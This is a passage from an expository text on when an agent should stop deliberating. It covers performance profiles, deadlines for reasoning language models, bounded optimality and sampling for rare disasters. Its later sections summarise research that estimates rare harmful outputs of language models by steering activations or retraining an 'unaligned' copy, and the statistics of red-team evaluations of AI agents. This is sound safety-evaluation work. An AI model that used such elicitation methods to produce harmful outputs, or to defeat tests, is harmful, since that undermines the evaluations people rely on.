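Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, tested a profile that keeps the history. In a *performance profile tree*, each branch is a path that earlier runs followed, and each fork gives the probabilities of what came next. The agent finds its place in the tree and works backwards from the branches ahead. Such a tree could in theory be enormous, but the program stores only paths that earlier runs took.

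They compared the tree with a simple curve of average quality and with a table that uses Hansen and Zilberstein's dynamic program. One task was to plan truck routes using real data on 15 trucks and 300 deliveries, with 1,000 problems for building the profiles and 500 for testing. The other was to schedule 100 jobs on a machine to minimize lateness, with 10,000 problems for building and 5,000 for testing. A score of 100% meant stopping at the best moment, judged in hindsight.

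| Method | Lowest score, truck routes | Lowest score, scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Average curve | 68% | 95% |
| Table with dynamic program | 13% | 7% |
| Performance profile tree | 93% | 99% |

These are the lowest average scores over a wide range of penalties for computing time. All three methods did well when the penalty was zero or extremely large, since the right choice was obvious. Between these extremes, the table often let the algorithm run far too long because it could not distinguish runs that had levelled off from runs that were still improving. So the method with the optimality proof did much worse than a plain average when its assumption failed. Adding other features of the solution, such as how evenly the work was spread across trucks, improved the tree's score only slightly, by at most three percentage points in the routing task.

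### Predicting from the current run alone

All these profiles require many earlier runs. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) point out in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* that building a profile often means solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which can take days or weeks. The designer has to start again after changing the algorithm, and the samples may not resemble the problems the agent later faces. In *Best-first Utility-guided Search*, Ruml and Do also objected to the need for extensive training data, and built the user's trade-off between time and solution cost directly into the search.

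Svegliato and colleagues kept the anytime algorithm but dropped the profile prepared in advance. About every tenth of a second, their controller records the quality of the current answer, fits a curve to all the recorded qualities and extrapolates it. The controller stops the algorithm when no point on the projected curve offers more utility than acting now, after subtracting the utility lost by waiting. A myopic version compares acting now with only the next point on the curve.

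One test of the method used the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 50 to 90 cities, the full method lost an average of 1.1% to 1.6% of the best possible utility, compared with 1.8% to 3.7% for Hansen and Zilberstein's policy with an advance profile. The myopic versions lost 14% to 37% with online prediction and 34% to 57% with the advance profile. Online prediction also did better on scheduling, facility placement and simulated robot navigation.

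In the robot task, quality depended on the probability of hitting an obstacle, and the algorithm gradually found safer paths. On one map of a coal mine, the full method achieved an average utility of 88, against 56 for the policy that used a profile built in advance. The team also ran its method on a real robot in an office full of boxes. When the utility function penalized time heavily, the robot took a dangerous path through the boxes, and when the penalty was light, it waited for a path that avoided them. The controller followed its utility function in both cases, so how safely the robot acted depended on how much that function penalized collisions.

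A fitted curve can beat a policy that was proved optimal because the proof assumes that the advance profile models the algorithm exactly. In practice, problems vary, and so do the speed and memory of the computer. Online prediction also assumes diminishing returns, since its designers chose curves of that shape to match the algorithms they tested. If a run levels off before a sudden improvement, its recorded history may give the controller no reason to wait.

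### Measuring quality without knowing the best answer

Every method here that monitors a run depends on knowing how good the current answer is. A route planner can measure the length of its route, but usually not how much longer it is than the shortest one. A route of length 260 is nearly optimal if the shortest possible route is 250, but terrible if the shortest is 100. Hansen and Zilberstein explain that researchers therefore often define quality relative to the optimum, which the agent does not know while it is deciding.

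This may partly explain why the table did so badly in Larson and Sandholm's tests. It used raw route lengths and lateness, so it grouped runs close to their optimum with runs far from it. The tree used the same measurements, but the path of each run gave it evidence about whether further improvement was likely.

For some problems, we can use a bound on the optimum instead. For the travelling salesman problem, Svegliato and colleagues used the length of the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the cities. No round trip can be shorter than this tree. They estimated the quality of the current trip by dividing this lower bound by the trip's length.

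Suppose the bound is 80, the shortest trip is 100, and the current trip is 105. The estimated quality is 80/105, or 76%, although the true quality is 100/105, or 95%. The agent knows its trip is at least 76% as good as the best one, but it cannot tell how much of the remaining gap is room for improvement and how much is due to a loose bound. If the estimated quality then stops rising, the algorithm may have found the best trip, or it may be stuck.

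The quality of other kinds of answer is even harder to measure. When an algorithm estimates a single number, such as a probability, its error is unknown until it converges on the exact value. When a planner produces a rough outline, the outline's value depends on how much work remains to fill in the details. Even a precise measure of quality reflects only what the model contains, so a robot whose map leaves out an obstacle may rate a dangerous path as very safe. A profile can also become inaccurate when conditions change.

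### When a late answer counts for nothing

So far, we have assumed that an answer loses value gradually as it is delayed. With a hard deadline, a late answer has no value, and the agent instead takes a *fallback action*, which has known, tolerable consequences and is meant for cases where the agent's reasoning is not adequate. A language model that reasons before answering resembles a contract algorithm here, because it may have nothing usable until it finishes.

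In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) studied such deadlines in simulated laboratory work. A language model saw noisy measurements of a sample and had to accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting earned 0, apart from a tiny handling penalty. If the model's answer was late or invalid, the system rejected the sample. Because the researchers had specified every probability, they could calculate the best decision exactly.

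Researchers compared two modes of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, one that answered directly and one that could think first. The first test had no deadline and also let the model ask for more work on the sample. Thinking reduced the average loss from imperfect decisions from 0.268 to 0.057, and much of the gain came from the model no longer asking for work there was no time to do. In a separate accept-or-reject test, thinking beat direct answers by 0.123 points per decision with a 60-second deadline but by only 0.005 with a 2.1-second deadline.

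To find out which answers were lost to the deadline, Barazandeh and colleagues recorded answers to 1,200 new decisions and then applied a 2.1-second deadline to the recordings. When thinking was allowed, about 45% of the answers arrived in time. These were worth 0.051 more than rejecting, on average, while the late ones were worth 0.251 more than rejecting. Most of the on-time answers involved no thinking, and no answer with more than 400 tokens (small chunks of text) of thinking met the deadline.

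An evaluator who knew only the share of answers on time and their average value would multiply the two and expect 0.45 × 0.16, or about 0.073 per decision. The system actually gained 0.45 × 0.051, or 0.023. The difference is

share on time × share late × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers).

Comparing only similar decisions reduced the predicted gain from thinking to 0.047, still twice the actual gain. An agent would make the same mistake if it took an algorithm's average quality from a profile and multiplied it by the chance of finishing on time. This works only if quality and speed are unrelated, but a hard problem may both take longer and benefit more from thought.

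The replay cannot separate the effect of thinking from that of difficulty. In a later test, sorting decisions by difficulty removed about half of the overestimate. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, the simple multiplication again overstated thinking's advantage, but the repeat did not confirm the first replay's finding that direct answers delivered more value at 2.1 seconds. The error also depends on the fallback. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if a late answer meant *accepting* the sample, the multiplication understated thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

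How many answers are late depends on how busy the computer is as well as on the problem, so a performance profile measured under light load can be badly wrong under heavy load. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, but each answer came more slowly, and the share of thinking answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1.4%.

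One remedy is to request a direct answer and a thinking answer at the same time. The system uses the thinking answer if it arrives before the deadline and the direct answer otherwise, and it rejects the sample only if both fail. As in the doubling construction, the short run provides an answer if the longer one does not finish. In a replay of recorded answers, requesting both scored an average of 0.008 points more per decision than the better single mode at each deadline, and cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test on 600 new decisions was inconclusive.

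## Bounded optimality, which judges the program instead of each decision

When a system requests a direct answer and a thinking answer together, its designers have decided in advance whether the second request is worthwhile, rather than having the system work this out for each sample. They decide by comparing how whole arrangements perform over many samples. Bounded optimality applies this kind of judgment to agents in general. Horvitz used the term in 1987, and Russell and Subramanian later defined it mathematically and built simple programs that provably meet the definition.

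### The best program a machine can run

The definition starts with the *agent function*, which gives the agent's action at each moment for every possible history of observations. The action can be null, for instance while the agent is still thinking. Two agents that reach the same answers at different speeds therefore have different agent functions.

A *machine* M runs a program one step at a time. At each step it takes in the latest observation, updates the program's memory and outputs an action. Every program that fits on M produces an agent function, and Russell and Subramanian call the set of these functions the *feasible set* of M. It is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because a program must produce each action at the right moment, not just eventually.

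The designer also needs a utility function U, which scores whole histories of the world, and a set of environments with a probability *p*(E) for each environment E. The value of a program *l* on machine M is its average score:

V(*l*, M) = sum over E of *p*(E) × U(the history that results when M runs *l* in E).

A perfectly rational agent has the highest-scoring of all agent functions, while a *bounded-optimal program* has the highest V among the programs that M can run.

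For chess under tournament rules, the perfectly rational agent function exists mathematically, but no program on an ordinary computer produces it. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has only a finite number of possible programs (2 to the power of about 67 million), so at least one must have the best expected score, though Russell and Subramanian did not say which.

### Decisions that need no justification of their own

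Bounded optimality avoids the regress that metalevel rationality leads to, because a bounded-optimal program can follow a crude rule such as "stop after ten seconds". The rule is justified if no other program for the machine does better overall, and the program never has to work through that justification. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* similarly concludes that rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer.

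The best program can be wrong in a case where a worse program is right. A forum post, *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, gives an example. A computer generates a random string of 128 hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f) and scrambles it with a function that is practically impossible to reverse. An agent sees the scrambled version and has to guess how many times the letter e appeared in the original. Each character has a one-in-sixteen chance of being an e, so the best general guess is 8. (The post gives 32, because it counts bits instead of characters.) The answer in the post's example is 10, so a program that always guessed 10 would get this case right but do worse on average.

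Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, concluded that the notion of a rational action "does not make sense for bounded systems", and that one can only ask which configuration of the agent does best on average. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead suggests that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources it had when it made them. The two views can disagree about a chess program that blunders when it could have found the right move by using another thirty seconds it had available. A reviewer of that one decision would find fault, but the program is still bounded-optimal if its way of rationing time wins more games than any other.

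Judging programs instead of actions can also change which behaviour counts as rational. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the game lasts a known number of rounds, players with unlimited reasoning power always betray. But Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that simple machines with limited memory can mostly cooperate in equilibrium, as long as their number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

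### Three procedures and an uncertain deadline

To construct bounded-optimal programs, Russell and Subramanian considered only a very simple kind. The agent has a stock of decision procedures, each with a fixed running time and a *quality*, which is the average reward for following its recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When a signal marks the deadline, the agent immediately follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

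In their example, one procedure takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the last takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds. Suppose the agent runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, which finishes at 7 seconds. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time, and the agent then earns 0.2. It falls after 7 seconds 30% of the time, and the agent earns 0.5. The program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives a value for every sensible program:

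| Procedures, in order | When each finishes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second | 2 s | 0.16 |
| 5-second | 5 s | 0.25 |
| 7-second | 7 s | 0.21 |
| 2-second, 5-second | 2 s, 7 s | 0.25 |
| 2-second, 7-second | 2 s, 9 s | 0.21 |
| 5-second, 7-second | 5 s, 12 s | 0.25 |
| All three | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.25 |

The highest-quality procedure is worth only 0.21 by itself because it usually finishes too late. The pair is worth 0.25, the same as the 5-second procedure alone. Running the 2-second procedure first gives the agent something to act on between 2 and 5 seconds, which adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, but it also delays the better answer by 2 seconds, which loses 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If the 2-second procedure had quality 0.3, the pair would be worth 0.30 and the 5-second procedure alone would still be worth 0.25.

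A quick first answer is useful here only because the agent gets a signal when time runs out. Without the signal, it has to commit before it knows whether the deadline has passed. An agent that ran both procedures and then acted would succeed only if the deadline fell after 7 seconds, so running both would be worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while the 5-second procedure alone would still be worth 0.25. Russell and Subramanian describe an agent in this position as "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff" and leave the case out of their analysis.

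They also proved that a single procedure is enough when the time pressure is predictable. With a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a fixed penalty per second, it is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time. The best choice is the 5-second procedure for a 6-second deadline, and the 7-second procedure for a penalty of 0.05 per second.

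### A simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. A correct reading scores 1, a misreading scores 0, and sending the letter to a reject bin scores something in between. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and the machine must put the current one in a bin by then.

A real system of the time used a single neural network on a chip. The simulation had 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for *t* seconds was assumed to read correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), which is 59% for one second, 83% for two and 99% for five. The researchers compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network, and with two rules of thumb that picked a network expected to finish in 50% or 90% of cases. All of these methods rejected the letter if no network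 had finished.

The best sequence and the best single network both did the most useful work per second when letters arrived at about six a minute. At that rate, the sequence was about 7% better on the same hardware, because it ran a short network before a longer one and so rejected fewer letters. The 50% rule was as good as the best single network when letters arrived very fast, but fell far behind once the average gap between letters exceeded five seconds.

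In a second test, the researchers kept the average gap at 20 seconds but varied how unpredictable the gaps were. Greater unpredictability hardly affected the sequence, and its advantage over the best single network grew. They concluded that an agent facing unexpected demands should have a range of default responses, from crude to sophisticated. The 7% figure depends on the assumed accuracy curve and arrival times, so it shows what a better program can gain on the same machine but doesn't predict the gain in a real sorting office.

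### Programs for any kind of time pressure

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a small change to the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian addressed this the way computer scientists do when they compare algorithms, by ignoring constant factors in running time. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor *k* would make it do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. The main version of the definition compares the programs' worst results among environments of equal complexity.

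The definition speeds up the machine because allowing more time would not make sense for programs that choose their own running time and trade it against quality. A program that meets the definition is "basically along the right lines", but that is little reassurance if *k* is enormous.

A *universal* program meets the definition under every kind of time pressure in a family, provided that time pressure never changes the ranking of actions. Russell and Subramanian built one with the doubling construction for contract algorithms, running programs suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in order. If each of these is the best for its deadline, running the universal program on a machine four times as fast is enough to match any program designed for a particular kind of time pressure.

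None of the three procedures above finishes within 1 second. The 2-second procedure is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second procedure is best for a deadline of 8 seconds. The universal program therefore runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one. On a machine four times as fast, it produces an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is again uniform over 10 seconds, the program is worth about 0.55, more than double the 0.25 of the best program on the original machine.

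Most of that improvement comes from the faster machine, on which a program designed for this deadline would be worth about 0.58. On the original machine, the universal program would finish the 7-second procedure at 11 seconds, after the last possible deadline, and would be worth only 0.16. The program's generality therefore reduces its value only slightly on the fast machine, but by more than a third on the slow one.

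A universal program also needs outside help to stop at the right time. Suppose there is no deadline, but each second of computation subtracts a fixed penalty from the value of the answer. On the original machine, if the penalty is 0.05 per second, the agent should run the 7-second procedure, for a net gain of 0.35. If it is 0.2, every procedure's total penalty exceeds the value of its answer, and the agent should not start. The universal program produces the same answers at the same times in both cases, so its results alone can't determine when it should stop.

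Russell and Subramanian describe two ways to supply the missing information. One is a signal that the deadline has arrived. The other is an *aspiration level*, Simon's term for the threshold at which a satisficer stops searching. Here the threshold is the quality that the best program for the actual cost of time would have reached when it acted, 0.7 in the first case and 0 in the second. On a sufficiently fast machine, the universal program reaches this level no later than the specialized program would, and stops there. But setting the level exactly requires knowing how well the specialized program would do, so the designer has to solve much of the specialized problem anyway.

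An agent therefore cannot judge whether its answer is good enough from the answer's quality alone. It also needs to know how much it loses by delaying, and further work on the problem itself may never reveal that.

### Disasters in an average

For safety, much depends on the probabilities and utilities used to calculate V. Suppose a fast program gains 1 on every ordinary decision but loses 10,000 in a certain rare situation. A careful program checks for that situation first, which reduces its gain to 0.9 but avoids the loss. If the situation arises once in a million decisions, the fast program averages about 0.99 per decision and is better. If it actually arises once in ten thousand, the fast program averages about zero. Underestimating the loss by the same factor of 100 has the same effect. If the loss is actually 1,000,000, the fast program averages about zero even when the situation arises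 only once in a million decisions.

In all these cases, even flawless optimization by the designer weighs a disaster correctly only if the probability and harm assigned to it are both correct. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argued that designing machines to optimize a fixed, known objective becomes untenable in real applications because people find it hard to specify objectives completely and correctly. In the 2017 interview, he compared the danger to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Bounded optimality does not protect against this, since a better program for the wrong utility function pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

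Even with the right numbers, the guarantee is about average performance. At one disaster per million decisions, the fast program has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a million independent decisions. It is still the better program, but an operator can't tell from that whether the next decision is the dangerous one. A designer could apply the risk standard by considering only programs whose chance of disaster is below a limit, but would have to calculate that chance from the same assumed set of environments.

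The mail sorter shows how an average can hide differences between cases. The simulation represents each network only by its average accuracy. Once a network has finished, the machine follows its reading, whether the address is neatly printed or smudged. It rejects a letter only if the next one arrives too soon, never because the reading is doubtful. A less restricted program could reject doubtful readings, but under bounded optimality it should do so only if that raises the average score. If a misdirected blood sample scores the same zero as a misdirected postcard, the designer has no reason to add extra checks for blood samples.

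The asymptotic definition compares programs by their worst cases, which does not guarantee safety. If every program that fits on the machine can end in disaster, the one with the least bad worst case still meets the definition.

### Das's two objections

Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, considered bounded optimality the right goal for designing agents but raised two difficulties. He wrote that the theory has "shifted the burden of rationality to the designer, but the burden still exists".

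His first objection is that a program can be optimal only for some expected set of problems, and the theory does not specify which set to use. The designer's beliefs about it may be completely wrong, and if we can choose any set, almost any behaviour might be optimal for one of them. Russell notes a related problem in psychology, where researchers have reinterpreted many human errors as the result of a program well suited to the brain's limits. He says that, with enough assumptions, one can show this for the "so-called mistakes" that people make.

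Das answers that the relevant problems are those the agent would meet in deployment, so researchers should test it on problems that are as realistic as possible. This is good advice for ordinary performance, where tests soon expose a wrong assumption about what is common, but it helps much less with disasters. A realistic test of a thousand cases will probably not include a one-in-a-million situation, so a program that skips the check for it will score better.

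The second objection is that finding the best program is itself intractable. Das imagines an agent that must make 100 yes-or-no predictions and learns after each whether it was right. Even if we specify its computing resources exactly, no known learning method is clearly the best across different subjects. An agent with many tasks is even harder to design, because it has to share its resources among them, and the best program overall might not be the best for any single task.

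For the simple programs in the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian proved that some optimal sequence always runs its procedures in order of increasing quality. With 40 networks, that still leaves 2^40 sequences, or about a trillion. Dynamic programming avoids checking them one by one by recording the best value of any sequence that ends with a given network at a given time, and extending these sequences network by network. For 40 networks, this takes on the order of a million steps. But the work grows with the networks' total running time, and a result of John Binder's suggests that this is hard to avoid. An algorithm that can learn about an arbitrary deadline distribution only by evaluating it at one time after another may need exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

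Russell recommends starting with restricted machines and environments, where an exact solution is possible. Russell and Subramanian also relaxed the goal, through the asymptotic definition and a theorem on learning nearly optimal programs. Das would drop the demand for proof and use the best known program, the one we would choose "if we had to hand over control of our own behavior" in that field. That is a sensible way to choose among programs, but the best known program may still be too dangerous to run, and a designer cannot determine whether it is from a ranking alone.

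The machine's limits may also change while it runs. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (Musslick and Masís, 2023) points out that people can loosen some of their own mental limits by learning. With training, for example, they can do two tasks at once that used to interfere with each other. The agent's present computations then help determine its future limits, so it has to weigh immediate rewards against practice. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes something similar in artificial agents, which can store programs and intermediate results that bring later tasks within the same budget of work. Russell and Subramanian foresaw that a learning agent might have no stable best program and would have to rewrite itself as it became obsolete. A proof that the original program was optimal would not cover its replacements.

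## Rare disasters and how many possibilities to consider

Bounded optimality is based on a program's average performance over everything that might happen, but the program can usually examine only a few possibilities before it acts. A simple way to choose them is to imagine outcomes at random. Each imagined outcome is a *sample*, and samples are *representative* if outcomes come up in proportion to their probabilities. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might picture the traffic once or twice and take the route that does better. One sample is often enough for a choice like this, but half a million may be too few when one of the possible outcomes is a rare disaster.

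### When one sample is enough

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, studied an agent that chooses between two actions, exactly one of which will turn out to be right. Let *p* be the probability that the likelier action is right, given everything the agent believes. An agent that could use all its beliefs would always pick that action and be right with probability *p*. The sampling agent instead draws *k* samples and picks the action that is right in most of them. For odd *k*, the chance that it picks the likelier action is

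*q* = sum over *j* from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k* of C(*k*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*),

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* samples out of *k*. Its accuracy is then

*q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*).

The second term is there because an agent that picks the less likely action is sometimes lucky.

Suppose *p* is 0.7. With one sample, *q* is also 0.7, so the accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three samples, *q* is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and the accuracy is 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 0.61. The last column below averages over all values of *p* from 0.5 to 1, treated as equally likely.

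| Samples | Accuracy at *p* = 0.7 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 61% | 70% |
| 5 | 63% | 71.4% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 75% |

On average, the first sample provides two-thirds of the accuracy that sampling can add. Deciding from one sample lowers accuracy by at most 12.5 percentage points, whatever *p* is.

Each sample also takes time that the agent could spend on its next decision. Suppose a right choice earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, sampling takes one second and acting takes five. An agent that draws one sample earns 0.333 on average every six seconds, or 0.056 a second. With three samples, it earns 0.4 every eight seconds, or 0.05 a second. Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best when acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. On their assumptions, one sample and three do exactly equally well when acting takes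 nine times as long. Letting the agent stop early when its first samples agreed made little difference to how many it needed.

This result assumes a long series of similar decisions, so that the agent can use the time it saves to earn more. It also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that none loses much more than a right choice gains. If a wrong choice loses 2 instead of 1 while a right choice still gains 1, an agent facing decisions with *p* = 0.6 loses 0.2 per decision on average, even when it always picks the likelier action. Vul and colleagues note that such an agent should stall, because deciding faster would make it lose more in the same time.

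People seem to deliberate more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues estimated how many samples would account for participants' choices in 25 earlier experiments on repeated guessing, and found that the number rose with the money at stake (a correlation of 0.61). But the sums were small, and the theory does not cover a choice that could kill the person making it.

### How many samples it takes to notice a disaster

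In Russian roulette, a player loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at their own head and pulls the trigger. Playing is the better choice in five of the six possible outcomes. An agent that sampled possible outcomes and chose the action that was right in most of them would play 83% of the time with one sample and 93% with three, and more samples would make it even more likely to play. Counting samples this way works in Vul and colleagues' problem because all mistakes there are equally bad.

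An agent can instead average the utilities of the outcomes it imagines. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu valued surviving the game at 1 and dying at −1,000,000,000. With these utilities, a single imagined death makes the average negative, so the agent plays only if none of its *n* samples contains a death, which has probability (5/6)^*n*. It needs 51 samples to decline at least 99.99% of the time.

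Most real dangers are much less likely than one in six. Lieder and colleagues considered an action that has a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster and otherwise changes utility by at most 1. Their example was riding a motorcycle without a helmet. The action's expected utility is about −1,000, so the agent should decline. But the probability that *n* representative samples all miss the disaster is (1 − 0.000001)^*n*, so the agent needs almost 700,000 samples to have even a 50% chance of noticing it.

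With fewer samples, the estimate is right on average but almost never close to the true value. Suppose every ordinary outcome is worth 1, and a thousand agents each draw a thousand samples. About 999 of them will see no disaster and value the action at 1. The other will see one disaster and value the action at about −1,000,000. The average of their estimates is close to the true value of −999, but no single agent's estimate is close to it.

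### Sampling in proportion to importance

The agent can do much better by imagining disasters more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*. Let *p*(*o*) now be the true probability of outcome *o*, and let *q*(*o*) be the probability that the agent imagines it. The agent multiplies the utility of each imagined outcome by the weight *p*(*o*)/*q*(*o*) and averages the results. The average is correct in expectation as long as the agent has some chance of imagining every outcome that matters.

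In the one-in-a-million case, suppose the agent imagines the disaster half the time. Each imagined disaster gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, and contributes −2,000. Each ordinary outcome gets a weight of about 2 and contributes 2. The average of −2,000 and 2 is −999, the true value. With ten samples, the agent has a one-in-1,024 chance of missing the disaster.

How often should the agent imagine each outcome? To make the estimate vary as little as possible, it should sample in proportion to the outcome's probability multiplied by the distance between the outcome's utility and the expected utility. The agent does not know the expected utility, since that is what it is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues therefore measured the distance from a rough reference point, such as zero or the average of past outcomes. With zero, the rule becomes

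*q*(*o*) proportional to *p*(*o*) × |*u*(*o*)|,

which they call *utility-weighted sampling*. The disaster then counts for 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000, and all ordinary outcomes together count for about 1. A single sample will be the disaster about 99.9% of the time.

This rule also lets the agent decide by counting again. An outcome's weight is now proportional to 1/|*u*(*o*)|, so multiplying the weight by the outcome's utility leaves only a plus or minus sign. The agent can count whether more of its samples are good or bad, because large losses already come up more often. When comparing two actions, it should favour events in which the actions' results differ most. Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of winning $99 and otherwise loses $1, and the alternative is $1 for certain. The ticket does $98 better than the alternative if it wins and $2 worse if it loses, so the agent imagines a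 win about 84% of the time and usually chooses the ticket, which is worth $9 on average.

An agent that uses utility-weighted sampling can still accept a risk. If the disaster has a utility of −100,000 instead of −1 billion, the expected utility of the action is about 0.9, and the agent should accept. The disaster then has a sampling weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the ordinary outcomes, so an agent that draws one sample wrongly declines about 9% of the time. If it follows the majority of three samples, it wrongly declines about 2% of the time.

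The estimate itself can still be far off. If the agent draws one sample and it is the billion-point disaster, the method values the action at −1,000,000,000, about a million times too low. The agent still makes the right choice, but that figure would badly mislead it about how much to pay for insurance. Lieder and colleagues argue that people accept a similar distortion. In their study, participants estimated how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and tended to overestimate the frequency of events they considered more extreme. On average, they overestimated the number of murders by a factor of 159. This fits the theory but does not show that people sample in this way, since news coverage could also make murder seem common. *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* (2018) proposes a related model in which the right amount of exaggeration depends on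 how much time the agent has.

### Disasters that the agent never imagines

To apply the rule, an agent must already be able to generate the extreme outcome, recognize it as extreme and give it a rough probability. In the learning model that Lieder and colleagues propose for the brain, each experience strengthens the link between an action and its outcome, and extreme outcomes strengthen it more, so a driver who has had one serious crash will imagine crashes often. But all links start at zero, so the agent never imagines an outcome that has never followed the action, however terrible it would be.

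Researchers who measure rare failures of language models face the same difficulty. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model would give a harmful answer to a given question. They altered the model's internal activity to make such answers more common, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results to correct for the change. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling,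 even after counting the computation used for training.

These methods can fail without any visible sign. Suppose a failure can happen in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The altered model produces the first kind in half of its samples, but the second in only one in a billion. A batch of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain only the first kind of failure and yield an estimate of one in a million, with a standard error of about 3%, when the true figure is two in a million. The method is still correct on average, because about one batch in a million will contain the second kind and give an estimate that is far too high. Yang and colleagues warn that you cannot tell from the weights in a batch whether the sampler has missed some path to the event.

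Recognizing harmful answers is as important as drawing enough samples to find them. Angell and colleagues used another language model to judge which answers were harmful, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, an estimate of a one-in-a-million risk will mostly reflect the judge's errors, however many samples the researchers draw.

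Small differences in the situation can also change the risk greatly. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million attempts. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, the estimate rose to 19%. An agent that studies one version of a situation thoroughly may therefore learn little about the risk in a slightly different version.

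### What a clean record can show

So far, the agent knew the disaster's probability and only had to notice the danger. Often it has to infer the probability from experience. An action that has never failed in *n* independent trials could still have some failure rate *r*. The probability of seeing no failures is then (1 − *r*)^*n*, or about e^(−*nr*), which falls to 5% when *nr* is about 3. Any failure rate above 3/*n* would therefore have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

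Under the *rule of three*, if *n* trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a certain complication can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use the rule when they have more than 30 cases. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses it to plan tests of AI agents, and estimates that showing a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred runs in each condition.

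An agent needs about three million trials without a disaster to bound the disaster rate at one in a million. This takes five weeks at one trial a second, and more than 340 years at one an hour. The trials must also be independent and resemble the situations the agent will face. Even three million such trials in a simulator provide no evidence about outcomes missing from its model.

Even a long record without failures can be weak evidence about very rare ones. Suppose an agent wants to know whether its failure rate is one in a million or half that. By the formula in Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), 100,000 trials without a failure shift the odds between these two possibilities by only about 5%. Kaur argues that making tests more revealing helps more than adding tests. If a dangerous system would fail a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a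 single pass cuts the odds that the system is dangerous by a factor of nine, though those two percentages are hard to know.

Repeated attempts can also make a clean record less reassuring. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, considered a dangerous four-step task in which an AI agent had failed all ten trials of each step. They asked how many attempts at a step the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 (with 97.5% confidence) if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress after each failure.

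In other cases, the rule of three is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule's caution adds up when an agent combines several risks. Suppose ten parts of a machine have each passed 3,000 independent trials. The rule bounds each part's failure rate at 0.1%, and adding the ten limits gives 1%. But if the rates added up to 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about e^(−30), which is practically zero. Taken together, the trials bound the total at about 0.1%.

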